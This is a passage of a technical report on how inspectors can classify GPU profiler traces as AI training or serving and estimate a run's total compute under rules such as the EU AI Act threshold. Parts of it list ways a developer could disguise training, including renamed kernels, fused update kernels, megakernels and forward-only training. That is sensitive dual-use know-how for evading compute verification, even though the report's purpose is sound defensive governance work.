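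The timing may be irregular too. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) describes a scheduler that delays DiLoCo exchanges that would disturb serving on the same infrastructure. This shows that a developer can choose when the exchanges happen.

A short recording would usually miss the exchanges between groups. In Lidin and colleagues' run, a ten-second trace started at a random moment would overlap with an exchange only about 6% of the time. But it would almost always catch training inside a group, because the group's eight GPUs used FSDP and kept gathering weights and scattering gradients. Google's groups likewise use ordinary data parallelism internally. For now, rare synchronisation mostly hides the links between groups, so an inspector could recognise each group as training but underestimate the size of the whole run.

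A developer could remove even the gradient traffic inside a group by using only tensor parallelism there. Each GPU would then compute and keep the gradients for its own part of every weight matrix, and nearly all the remaining traffic would be the token-sized all-reduces that serving also produces. The inspector would have to look for the backward pass in the kernels instead.

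## Reading traces from compiled and fused code

Many of the signs of training and serving described so far are names, such as "AddmmBackward0" or "reshape_and_cache_flash_kernel". These names often disappear even when a company isn't trying to hide anything, because the usual ways of speeding up a program merge kernels, rename them or launch them in bulk. An inspector should expect at least one of these techniques on any machine that does serious work.

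### What a kernel name is worth

A kernel is a function, and whoever wrote it chose its name. The profiler copies that name into the trace. The GPU doesn't use the name to run the computation, so a developer can rename a kernel without changing its speed or results.

An ordinary setting can also change a kernel's name. AMD ran one model in SGLang with two number formats for the key-value cache. The attention kernel appeared as "mla_dec_stage1_bf16_a16w16_subQ16_mqa16" with one format and as "mla_a8w8_qh16_qseqlen1_gqaratio16" with the other. A rule that identified decode by searching for "dec" would have missed the second name.

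Software that reads traces still relies heavily on kernel names. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a tool that traces a PyTorch model and sorts its kernels into nine types by matching their names against known patterns. The types are matrix multiplication, attention, fused feed-forward layers, softmax, two kinds of normalisation, cross-entropy, position encoding and reductions such as sums. The patterns account for the different naming conventions in NVIDIA's libraries, PyTorch's own kernels and compiled code.

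This is enough for AutoKernel to find slow kernels. It would help an inspector much less, since none of the nine types is a backward pass, a weight update or a read of the key-value cache. Cross-entropy is the only type that suggests training, and a developer can also compute it to test a finished model.

AutoKernel then has an AI agent rewrite the slow kernels. The agent edits one kernel, a fixed test checks the results and measures the speed, and the tool keeps the new version if it is correct and more than 1% faster. Each attempt takes about 90 seconds, so the agent can make 300 to 400 attempts overnight. The program may then contain kernels whose names are not on any list.

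The names of matrix-multiplication kernels may stay in use longer than other kernel names, because NVIDIA has already tuned its own versions well. AutoKernel's starting version reached only 278 trillion operations per second on an H100, while NVIDIA's library exceeds 800 trillion. But Jaber and Jaber also report that one user needed only a single prompt and about three minutes to get a 4-bit matrix-multiplication kernel that ran 1.63 to 2.15 times as fast as NVIDIA's CUTLASS kernels. Six months later, *ForgeTrain* (2026) described AI agents that write a whole training framework, including its kernels. An inspector who keeps a list of kernel names would have to update it constantly.

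### Graph compilers

A graph compiler analyzes many framework operations together and generates new kernels for them. In PyTorch, developers turn it on with torch.compile, which usually generates kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. XLA, the compiler behind JAX, merges operations similarly.

PyTorch (2026) gives a small example in which a program multiplies two arrays, adds a third and applies a sigmoid function:

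| Version | Kernels in the trace |
|---|---|
| Separate | mul_kernel, add_kernel, sigmoid_kernel |
| Compiled | triton_poi_fused_add_mul_sigmoid_0 |
| Compiled, short names | triton_0 |

The separate kernels read or write a whole array eight times. The fused kernel does so four times, because the intermediate results stay in the chip's registers. Every version does the same arithmetic, but fusion reduces memory traffic, so an inspector shouldn't expect a compiled program to move as many bytes as an uncompiled one.

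According to AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (2026), "poi" in a kernel name stands for pointwise, so the kernel processes each number separately. The compiler lists the merged operations alphabetically, so the name doesn't show their order. The most useful prefix for an inspector is "triton_for_", which marks an operation on a whole list of arrays and typically belongs to an optimizer step.

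A setting determines whether the compiler uses descriptive names or short ones. AMD found in PyTorch's source code that descriptive names have been the default since version 2.6. PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* (2023) still says they are off by default, to help the compiler reuse earlier results. A trace full of names like "triton_0" may therefore come from an older version of PyTorch or an innocent attempt to save compilation time.

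Short kernel names hardly affect TraceLens's estimate of total arithmetic, as long as the matrix multiplications are still recognisable. In an example from AMD, a kernel reads two arrays of 8 × 4,096 × 8,192 two-byte numbers and writes a third of the same size, moving 1.61 gigabytes in 505 microseconds. TraceLens can calculate the amount of data moved from the shapes alone, but it needs the name to estimate the arithmetic, so with short names its estimate for this kernel falls from 1.34 billion operations to zero. By comparison, a single matrix multiplication in the same layer, which expands the data from a width of 2,048 to 8,192, takes about 1,100 billion operations.

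Matrix multiplications often remain recognizable in a compiled trace because the compiler can keep using a library kernel for them. In the matrix example from Hugging Face, compilation combined "aten::mm" and "aten::add" into a single "aten::addmm" on the host, but the GPU ran the same "ampere_bf16_s16816gemm" kernel as before.

PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* warns that host events for Triton kernels contain less information than ordinary host events. But AMD found tensor shapes in traces from PyTorch 2.4 and 2.11 when shape recording was turned on. Hand-written Triton kernels may have no host event at all.

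According to the same guide, "CompiledFunction" appears only when the program asks PyTorch to track gradients for at least one input. An inspector who finds it in a supposed serving trace should ask why, but a developer may have left gradient tracking on by mistake. "CompiledFunctionBackward" is much stronger evidence of training because it shows that a backward pass ran.

### Replayed launch sequences

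CUDA graphs, which let the host launch a prepared sequence of kernels with a single call, affect the host's side of the trace more than the GPU's. Yu, in *CUDA Graph Kernel Annotations and Profiling*, records the forward pass of one small transformer layer, which has 13 kernels. The trace of one pass could take three forms:

| Recording | Host | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launches | Named operations, each linked to its kernels | 13 kernels |
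| Graph, kernel by kernel | One graph launch | 13 kernels, all on one stream |
| Whole graph | One graph launch | One event |

A kernel-by-kernel recording includes the kernels' names, durations and order, but not their links to framework operations, which would provide the input shapes. For collective operations, it also omits the message size and the group of GPUs involved. A kernel called "ncclDevKernel_AllReduce_Sum_f32_RING_LL" is evidently an all-reduce, but without those details the inspector can't tell whether it carried gradients.

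The host thread that normally runs the backward pass can also be missing from the trace. In *Autograd process isn't available when I profile via torch.profiler*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a developer reported this after putting the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update into one graph. Another user explained that the host no longer launches the graph's kernels one by one. So if a program uses graphs, a missing backward thread is not evidence of serving.

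A whole-graph recording contains much less detail. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityGraphTrace2* lists a start and end time, a graph ID, and the GPU and stream, but nothing about the kernels inside the graph. The inspector can still see how long each replay takes and how often it repeats. A graph reads its input from fixed memory addresses, so the program has to copy new data there before each replay. NVIDIA's *Performance Issues* describes how these copies appear before the launch. Their size may help distinguish training from serving, because a decode step needs far fewer new tokens than a training step.

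Kernel-by-kernel recording is worth the extra overhead, at least for short periods. In *Cuda graph profiling questions*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an NVIDIA employee wrote that Blackwell's hardware tracing also works inside graphs and can reduce this overhead significantly. The inspector should also make a whole-graph recording. Code on the GPU can launch graphs too, and NVIDIA notes that Nsight Systems can record the kernels in those graphs only with hardware tracing and a recent driver.

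From version 2.15, PyTorch lets developers label the kernels in a graph and restore details such as message sizes. Developers supply these details, so they are no better evidence than other annotations. The labels can also move kernels to invented streams in the exported trace, though the file keeps the real stream number in a separate field. An inspector should also ask for the unannotated export.

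### Hand-written fused kernels

A graph compiler follows general rules about what to merge. A programmer or an AI agent can write a kernel that combines steps the compiler would keep apart, including the ones that identify training. For a single linear layer, the backward pass and update might appear in these ways:

| Version | Kernels for one layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | dX multiplication, dW multiplication, gradient reduction, Adam update |
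| *ForgeTrain* | One kernel for dX, dW and the reduction, then the Adam update |
| *FORGE* | dX multiplication, then one kernel for dW and the Adam update |

In ForgeTrain, the kernel itself adds up gradients across GPUs, so an inspector may find no separate reduce-scatter for them. An NCCL log could miss this exchange, even though the gradients still travel between the GPUs.

*FORGE* (2026) removes the separate weight-update step. Each block of threads computes one tile of the gradient matrix, applies the optimizer to it immediately, and writes back the new weights and the optimizer's running averages, so the gradient never reaches the GPU's main memory. With 32-bit numbers, an ordinary program writes 4 bytes of gradient per weight and then moves 28 more for the update. The fused kernel moves 24 bytes per weight, or 1.6 gigabytes for an 8,192 × 8,192 layer.

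This kind of fusion doesn't suit every training run. With data parallelism or gradient accumulation, the optimizer can't apply each piece of the gradient as soon as it is ready, because it must update the weights with the combined gradient.

If the trace includes the fused kernel's input shapes, they may still identify it as training. A forward multiplication needs only X and the weights, while the fused kernel also needs dY, which has a row for every token, as X does, and two running averages the same size as the weights. However, AMD's *Tensor shape metadata in PyTorch profiler traces in TraceLens* (2026) explains that PyTorch records shapes only for operations that go through its dispatcher, the component that chooses which code to run. A hand-written kernel can bypass the dispatcher, so its shapes may be missing from the trace.

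Hand-tuned code can also make durations misleading. ForgeTrain's agents wrote a backward attention pass with four kernels, each of which could begin before the previous one had finished. The kernels overlapped by a total of 0.17 milliseconds in a pass of about 2 milliseconds, so an inspector who added up their durations would overestimate the pass's length.

Some programs don't use CUDA. *Meganeura* (2026) describes a compiler that trains and serves models through Vulkan and Metal, two interfaces originally built for graphics. It builds both jobs from the same forward graph and, for training, adds the gradients and an optimizer update. A profiler that records only CUDA activity would miss such a program, so an unexplained gap in a busy machine's trace is worth investigating. Meganeura doesn't support training across many GPUs, which limits the concern for now.

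### Single kernels that run a whole model pass

A megakernel runs an entire forward pass in one launch. Developers build them because starting a kernel takes time, which matters most when each kernel is short. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) gives figures for a model with 16 layers and seven launches per layer. An H100 needs about 740 microseconds to read the model's 2.48 gigabytes of weights. If each of the 112 launches wastes 5 microseconds, each pass takes 560 microseconds longer, and the speed falls from about 1,350 passes per second to 770.

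Some developers go further and put the loop over tokens inside the kernel too. *model-as-a-kernel* does this for a model with 135 million weights, which normally needs about 180 launches per token. A 500-token answer from that model could leave any of these traces:

| Version | Launches for the answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary kernels | About 90,000 |
| One kernel per forward pass | About 500 |
| One kernel per answer | 1 |

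When each pass runs as one kernel, the inspector can't see the individual operations but can still count decode steps. If a single kernel produces the whole answer, prefill and decode appear as one event. Adding timers inside the kernel might not fully restore the boundaries, because operations can overlap. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) explains that some megakernels load the weights for the next operation while other threads are still working on the current one.

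Collective operations may also disappear from the trace. The host can't launch an NCCL exchange in the middle of a megakernel, so the GPUs have to send data themselves. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) describes a method in which a GPU writes directly into another GPU's memory, without a matching call from the receiver. Logs of collective calls would then be empty, although the data still crosses the links.

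Experts used to have to build each megakernel by hand. *MPK* (2025) presents a compiler that produces them automatically, and *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) extends AutoKernel's agent from single kernels to whole models. Cohere (2026) has built a full serving system around a decode megakernel, with continuous batching and paged attention. Cohere's model could in theory produce about 470 tokens per second on an H100 but reached only 185 with vLLM, which explains the commercial interest.

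Megakernels probably won't replace ordinary kernels everywhere. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) compared designs in 13 cases and found that the best number of megakernels ranged from zero to four, depending on the model and batch size. An inspector is therefore likely to find traces that mix megakernels with ordinary ones.

All these whole-model kernels run inference. Training would benefit less from them, since its matrix multiplications often last hundreds of microseconds and a 5-microsecond delay makes little difference. A developer could still build one for training, so the inspector should check how long the kernel runs. For Hazy Research's model, a decode step takes at least 0.74 milliseconds. A training step on 8,192 tokens needs about 61 trillion operations, which take at least 62 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed. This check fails if one kernel can produce a whole answer,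 because 84 decode steps would also take 62 milliseconds.

### Recovering the missing information

The inspector should first ask for the compiler's output. With torch.compile, this can include the graph before and after optimization, the generated code, and a file that links each generated kernel to the original operations. PyTorch's *TorchInductor and AOTInductor Provenance Tracking* (2025) shows how to produce these files, but the feature has to be turned on when the program runs. If it wasn't, the generated code may still be on the machine. Hugging Face's compiled trace contains a hash (a short fingerprint of the compiled graph), and PyTorch stores the generated code under the same hash. PyTorch normally generates separate code for the forward and backward passes, so the inspector can look for a backward file.

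These files take almost no computing time to produce, but they expose some of the company's code, and the links in them can be incomplete. The *Provenance Audit* from Torch-Spyre, a project that connects PyTorch to IBM's Spyre AI chips, found that one field was present throughout one run but missing for both matrix multiplications in an earlier run. Another field, which lists all the original operations, was more reliable. For hand-written kernels, the company could provide the source code and a symbol table, which lists the functions in a compiled program. A symbol table alone adds little, since the kernels' developer chose those names.

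If the inspector needs to know that the declared source really produced the kernels on the machine, the next option is to rebuild them:

1. The company hands over the source code, the compiler version and the settings.
2. The inspector compiles the code for the same type of GPU on a trusted machine.
3. The inspector compares the resulting binaries, the files of machine instructions, with those from the production machine.

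Compiling the code takes little computing time. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds to compile a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with default settings and 387 seconds with the most thorough settings. The greater drawback is disclosure, because the inspector needs the full source code. If agents keep rewriting the code, the inspector also needs the exact version that was running. AutoKernel makes this easier because its version history records each improvement it keeps.

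Even if the company is honest, rebuilding its code may not produce the same kernels. With thorough settings, PyTorch's compiler times several variants of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so small timing differences can change its choice. The company could supply a record of those choices for the inspector to reuse. The inspector should also compare the machine instructions rather than the labels around them. Torch-Spyre's *Example Audit* (2026) warns that its source identifiers depend partly on the folder where the code is stored, so they change from one machine to another.

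A less intrusive option is to have the company run one declared job without compilation, graphs or custom kernels, and record it with shapes. The inspector can then compare that run's matrix shapes, total arithmetic and repeating cycle with those in the production trace. Jaber and Jaber cite average speedups from torch.compile of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training across more than 180 models, so ten minutes of compiled work would take about 23 minutes uncompiled for inference or 14 for training. The comparison run may also need more memory. For example, without FORGE's fusion, an 8-billion-parameter model needs another 16 gigabytes for its 16-bit gradients.

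The comparison run shows what the declared job does, but the production machine could have been running something else. For a megakernel, it would help to compare its output with that of an ordinary version of the same model. Model-as-a-kernel, for instance, has one in Hugging Face's transformers library. If both give the same answer to the same prompt, the inspector knows that the kernel can serve the model, but not whether it can also do something else.

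If the company refuses all of this or has lost the files, the inspector can use hardware counters instead, which don't depend on kernel names. Collecting them slows the job, and they may give only one set of totals for a megakernel's whole pass.

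## Deciding borderline cases and estimating scale

Most traces from ordinary software are easy to classify. The hard ones come from jobs that show some signs of training but not others. For these, an inspector needs a fixed order of checks and the option to answer "undecided" as well as "training" or "serving".

### Four checks in order

The checks start with the mark that has the fewest innocent explanations:

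1. Look for weight updates, meaning kernels that read whole weight matrices and write back changed ones. If they recur between passes, the answer is "training". A serving engine also replaces its weights when it loads a new version of the model, but it copies them from the host or the network and doesn't compute them.
2. Look for backward passes. If they contain dW multiplications, which compute the weight gradients, the answer is "training" unless the company can show that it never used the gradients to change a model. A backward pass without dW multiplications leaves the case undecided.
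3. Look for gradient exchange. If an all-reduce or reduce-scatter covers the model's weights and stays the same size when the batch grows, the answer is "training". This check is most useful when fused kernels hide the backward pass. A lack of gradient exchange means little.
4. Look for cache reads and token sampling. A long run of decode steps supports "serving", but only if the recording is continuous, covers every stream and contains none of the marks of training.

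In any other case, such as a recording that contains only large forward passes, the answer is "undecided", and the inspector should ask for more records.

A finding of "serving" requires stronger evidence than a finding of "training", because a single genuine training step proves that training took place, and no number of decode steps can rule it out. A GPU that serves users for 57 minutes of every hour and trains for the other three is doing both, so the inspector should judge each job separately and note how much of the GPU's time it took. The error rate of this procedure is unknown.

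### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the program adds to W. If W is N × N, A and B each have N × R numbers, where the rank R is often between 1 and a few hundred.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the company's researchers count the work for one token, where each step is a multiplication followed by an addition:

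Full fine-tuning: 3N²

Low-rank fine-tuning: 2N² + 6NR

The low-rank version still needs the forward pass and dX, because the error must pass back through W. It skips dW and computes only the much smaller gradients for A and B. For an 8,192 × 8,192 layer and a rank of 16, this takes 135 million steps instead of 201 million, or 67% as many.

The backward pass then takes about as much computation as the forward pass, an approximation that *DATE-LM* (2025) also uses. An inspector who expected it to take twice as much could reject a genuine training run. The shape of the small multiplications is better evidence. With 4,096 tokens, the gradient for A comes from multiplying an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 16 matrix. The result is 8,192 × 16, without the token dimension, as in any dW multiplication. Thin matrices alone don't prove training, because a server can also run a model with its added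 weights in place.

The optimizer update in low-rank fine-tuning is easy to miss in a trace because it can be so short. Thinking Machines reports that rank 1 adds 3 million weights to Llama 3.1 8B. At 28 bytes per weight, Adam moves 84 megabytes, which takes an H100 about 25 microseconds, compared with about 67 milliseconds to update all 8 billion weights. But a small update can still matter. Thinking Machines found that low-rank fine-tuning matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, though it can fall behind when the model has to absorb a large dataset.

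Using less arithmetic per token doesn't always cut the whole run's arithmetic by a third. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares low-rank and full fine-tuning on a model with 600 million weights. Low-rank fine-tuning needed more steps, so reaching the same goal still took 0.95 times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times as much at rank 64. Each figure comes from a single run. Time and energy are even less reliable guides. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that QLoRA, which also compresses the unchanged weights to four bits, was slower and used more energy than full fine-tuning.

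Low-rank fine-tuning is training by the checks above, but an agreement might still exempt most of it because it uses too little compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 70 billion × 1 billion operations, or 2.8 × 10^20. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement would start monitoring at 10^22 operations.

### Backward passes without updates

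Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its output, sometimes run backward passes that compute dX but not dW. The forward and backward passes then take about the same amount of computation, as they do in low-rank fine-tuning. An inspector could easily mistake such a trace for fine-tuning unless it includes matrix shapes, which let the inspector check for the thin gradient matrices and short update that low-rank fine-tuning produces.

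Other research computes weight gradients too. *DATE-LM* benchmarks methods that estimate how much each training example affects a model. One of these methods runs a backward pass over every example in a dataset and picks the examples whose gradients best match a target. In one experiment, this selection took about 10 hours on eight L40S GPUs, and the training that followed took 1.5 hours. An inspector who looked at a random moment during the experiment would have found backward passes without weight updates about 87% of the time.

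A long recording helps distinguish gradient accumulation from data selection. A program that accumulates gradients eventually updates the weights, while a selection program compares each gradient with the target, or saves a compressed copy, then moves on to the next example. If the recording contains no update over many more passes than anyone would plausibly accumulate, data selection becomes a credible explanation. The inspector still has to rule out that the host or another machine received the gradients and updated the weights. For that, the company would have to show its code or explain what was copied off the GPU.

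### Training with forward passes only

A developer can also train a model without a backward pass. One family of methods estimates a gradient by trial and error:

1. The program picks a random direction z, with one number for each weight. It moves all the weights a small distance ε along z, runs a forward pass and records the error, E₁.
2. It moves the weights the same distance the other way from where they started, runs the same data again and records E₂.
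3. It computes the slope s = (E₁ − E₂) / 2ε and changes the original weights w to w − ηsz, where η sets the size of the change.

There are no dW multiplications and almost no traffic, because GPUs that test different directions need to exchange only the slopes and their random-number seeds. The checks for backward passes and gradient exchange would therefore find nothing.

The check for weight updates would still work, because the program rewrites every weight three times per step. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, each rewrite moves 32 gigabytes and takes an H100 about 10 milliseconds. Serving does not require rewriting the weights between passes. An inspector should therefore define an update by its effect on the weights rather than by the presence of gradients.

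The method is harder to detect if the developer changes only a few million added weights, because rewriting them takes microseconds. If the developer also scores the model on answers it writes, the trace consists almost entirely of prefill and decode, and an inspector would probably mistake it for serving. The main protection is that the method is inefficient, since each pair of forward passes yields only one number, while a backward pass yields a gradient for every weight. Developers appear to use such methods mainly to fine-tune existing models.

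### Training jobs that look like serving

Developers regularly interrupt a training run to test the model. During a test, the GPUs run prefill and decode, or forward passes over text with known answers, so a recording made then could meet every condition for "serving". The inspector can avoid misclassifying the job by extending the recording until the test ends, or by returning to the same job later.

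Generating text to train another model is harder to distinguish from ordinary serving, because the trace shows the same kernels, cache reads and sampling whether a user reads the answer or a program saves it for a later training run. Unusually steady traffic might make an inspector suspicious, but processing large batches of documents for paying customers can also produce it.

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. If both happen on the same GPUs, a long enough trace contains both. Some developers run the two steps on separate GPUs, and Meta's internal profiling tool, Zoomer, can profile the generator and the trainer separately. The generator's trace looks like serving, except that new weights keep arriving, perhaps every few minutes. The inspector should find out which machine sends the weights and assess it together with the generator.

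### What an agreement counts as training

Whether these jobs count as training depends on the wording of the rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include in that total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a somewhat different rule. It would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

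The table applies both rules. "Probably" marks cases the Commission doesn't name but that seem to follow from its general principle of counting all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Activity | Likely answer from a trace | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Training | Counts | Counts |
| Selecting data by its gradients | Training or undecided | Probably counts | Counts if the selection depends on the current model |
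| Testing a model | Serving or undecided | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Generating private training data | Serving | Counts | Usually doesn't count |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Serving, if on separate machines | Probably counts | Counts |

The disagreement over generated data can involve a lot of computation. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100. If the generating model is as large as the model being trained, generation takes 20 operations per weight for each token the company keeps (2 for each of the 10 tokens generated), while training on that token takes 6. Erben and colleagues would normally leave out the computation for generation, because other developers could reuse the data, much like text written by people. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation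 among the activities to count.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in self-play and about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only updates would miss more than 99% of the operations. Both the Commission's principle and Erben and colleagues' rule would count the self-play operations too.

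Some borderline cases depend on facts that aren't on the machine, so no trace can settle them. The European Commission excludes generated data that is publicly accessible, so a company could change the status of a job by publishing its output. For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to weight updates, so the same generation job can count towards one threshold and not another. An inspector can report from a trace that a machine generated text for 30 days, but needs other records to find out where the text went.

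*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and notes that no comprehensive framework for governing inference computation exists yet. Until one does, anyone drafting an agreement should at least name the borderline activities in it.

### From one GPU to the whole run

Once the inspector has identified training, the next question is how much of it there was. The European Commission gives this formula:

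C = N × L × H × U

C is the total number of operations, N the number of GPUs, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one GPU and U the share of that speed the program achieves. If a trace includes matrix shapes, an analyst can replace H × U with a measured speed. Suppose one GPU's matrix multiplications total 2,000 trillion operations per training step, and a new step begins every five seconds. The GPU then averages 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models.

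If 10,000 GPUs work at that speed for 30 days, the total is:

10,000 × 400 trillion × 2,592,000 seconds = 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The trace supports only part of this calculation:

| Factor | Value | What a trace can show | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one GPU | 400 trillion per second | Nearly all of it, if shapes are present | Evidence that other GPUs and other days were similar |
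| Number of GPUs | 10,000 | A minimum, from the sizes of communicating groups | An inventory of the chips and what each one was doing |
| Duration | 30 days | Only the recorded minutes | Repeated traces or continuous telemetry |

Group sizes can show the minimum number of GPUs in a run. If eight GPUs share each layer and 1,250 copies of the model exchange gradients, the run uses at least 10,000 GPUs (8 × 1,250). It could be larger if several such clusters synchronise only occasionally. Duration is the hardest part of scale to estimate, because a two-minute trace covers only 1/21,600 of a 30-day run.

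The measured speed can include work that doesn't count toward the EU threshold. If the program recomputes the whole forward pass, about a quarter of the arithmetic in the trace is repeated work, which the European Commission excludes. Ignoring attention, only about 300 of the 400 trillion operations per second would then count, and the month's total would fall from above the threshold to 7.8 × 10^24, below it.

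The timing of the recording also matters. Meta's Zoomer automatically profiles training jobs at around iteration 550 to avoid start-up noise. That suits engineers, but it misses some of the slower periods that lower a run's average speed. Hardware failures may lower that average only slightly. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours or so reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

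A trace has some advantages over the plain formula. It lists each kernel separately, so the inspector can add up only those that belong to training, even if the GPU also serves users. In a mixture-of-experts model, it includes only the experts that ran. The inspector also doesn't have to guess the GPU's peak speed, which typically doubles when a program switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

The inspector can make a second estimate by allowing six operations per weight for each training token. The inspector can estimate the number of weights from the matrix shapes and ask the company how many tokens it used. By this rule, 1.04 × 10^25 operations would train a model with 70 billion weights on about 25 trillion tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation that included attention gave a total only about 6% higher than the rule does.

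The hardware method and the model method rarely give exactly the same estimate. Across 23 published estimates, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a company had broken the reporting rules. A twofold gap could have an innocent explanation, so the inspector should first ask for the figures behind each estimate.

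Errors in the separate factors also multiply. If the speed could be wrong by 20% and the number of GPUs and the duration by 10% each, the true total could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. The European Commission accepts a 30% error in developers' own estimates. With either margin, an analyst can tell this run from one a tenth the size, but not whether it crossed 10^25. Such close cases may become common. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

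The total may also have to include computation done before the recording began. The European Commission counts the computation used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on. A trace contains no history of the weights, so a 30-day run that continues from an older model looks the same in the trace as one that started from random weights. To count the earlier computation, the inspector would need the company's saved copies of the model, or records from whoever trained the earlier version.

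## Sampling a whole fleet

A large AI company can have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so an inspector can't read traces from every GPU all the time. The inspector has to choose which GPUs to record and when, and work out how much they can infer about the rest of the fleet from a clean sample. Companies that trace their own machines to find slow jobs have already solved part of this problem.

### Tencent's permanent kernel trace

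Tencent, a Chinese internet company, traces every kernel in training jobs on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. According to *ARGUS*, its system had run there for over six months by the middle of 2026. It combines three signals:

- Kernel activity comes from CUPTI and includes each kernel's name, timing and stream.
- Framework phases are the start and end of each forward pass, backward pass, optimizer update and exchange between GPUs. The training software marks these points, and the GPU records the time when it reaches them.
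- Call stacks show which Python function the host is running. A separate program reads them from the job's memory at intervals.

The training software supplies the phases, so they are no better evidence than annotations, even though they seem to answer the inspector's question directly. The kernel records are more useful.

Tencent tested the overhead on 8 and 32 GPUs. Kernel tracing slowed training by 1–2%, and collecting all three signals together slowed it by less than 2%. When Tencent left PyTorch's profiler on for a whole run, each step took 20–44% longer and the program eventually ran out of memory. With Nsight Systems, training produced invalid numbers at the tenth step on 8 GPUs and hung on 32 GPUs. Both tools remain suitable for short recordings, which is how engineers normally use them. Tencent didn't publish an overhead figure for the full cluster, but it expects the percentage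 to fall as models get larger.

ARGUS can run all the time partly because it summarises what it records. Training repeats the same kernels in the same order, so most of a trace is redundant. For each kernel name on each stream of each GPU, the software collects the durations in a time window, draws a smooth curve of how common each duration is, and splits the curve at its low points. If an all-gather kernel usually takes about 200 microseconds but sometimes takes 2,000, the curve has two humps. The software stores three numbers for each hump: the number of runs in it, their median duration, and the duration that 99% of them stayed below. This shrinks the kernel data from 10 MB per GPU per step to 2.7 KB.

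A summary like this keeps kernel names and counts but loses their order. It can also hide a small amount of training. The software ignores a low point in the curve unless enough runs lie on both sides of it, so 15 long matrix multiplications would be grouped with 20,000 short ones of the same name. They wouldn't change the median or the 99th percentile either, so summaries are better for choosing which full traces to read than for ruling out training on a machine. ARGUS keeps the full traces too, in a compact format.

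The table multiplies Tencent's figures up to 10,000 GPUs at 15 steps per minute, the rate Tencent uses in its own estimate:

| Record | Per GPU per step | 10,000 GPUs for a day |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch profiler | 48.8 MB | 10.5 PB |
| ARGUS, raw | 10.6 MB | 2.3 PB |
| ARGUS, compact traces | 443 KB | 96 TB |
| ARGUS, summaries of kernels and phases | 18.7 KB | 4 TB |

### Ant Group, Meta and Google

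*FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch's profiler produced 5.5 GB per step for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 512 GPUs, or about 11 MB per GPU. That is close to ARGUS's raw figure but less than a quarter of what Tencent got from the same profiler. Different settings could explain much of the gap. *FLARE* also compared its own logs with PyTorch's on 16 GPUs, and the percentages it gives imply that PyTorch's logs took roughly 200 MB per GPU per step with everything on, 44 MB without call stacks, and 31 MB without call stacks or matrix layouts. An inspector would therefore save far more storage by leaving out call stacks than by leaving out matrix layouts.

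FLARE itself records much less. It runs on more than 6,000 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and times only the matrix multiplications, the communication kernels and a few Python functions. This tracing slowed language-model training by 0.43% on 1,024 GPUs. FLARE also records the input layout of the kernels it intercepts, which could help an inspector find the multiplications that produce weight gradients. It would miss most optimizer kernels and cache writes, but it adds up the time the GPU spent on kernels it doesn't trace, and an inspector could ask about any machine where that time was unusually long.

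Meta's profiling platform, Zoomer, covers both training and serving. In November 2025, Meta said Zoomer works across hundreds of thousands of GPUs and generates tens of thousands of reports a day. It starts profiling automatically only in training jobs, near step 550, while in serving jobs an engineer or a load test has to trigger profiling. A single GPU's trace can exceed 2 GB.

Two other Meta tools supply Zoomer with data. Dynolog, a background program on each server, monitors the machine continuously and can also start PyTorch traces on hundreds of GPUs with one command (Coutinho, 2022). Strobelight manages 42 profilers, including some for GPUs, and runs a basic set of them on every production server. It starts them at random, because a profiler that always ran at noon would miss how traffic changes over the day. Each day it adjusts the probability of starting them to collect roughly the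 number of samples an engineer asked for. Meta also weights each sample so that the totals represent the whole fleet. If Strobelight records one server a tenth as often as another, each of the first server's samples counts ten times as much.

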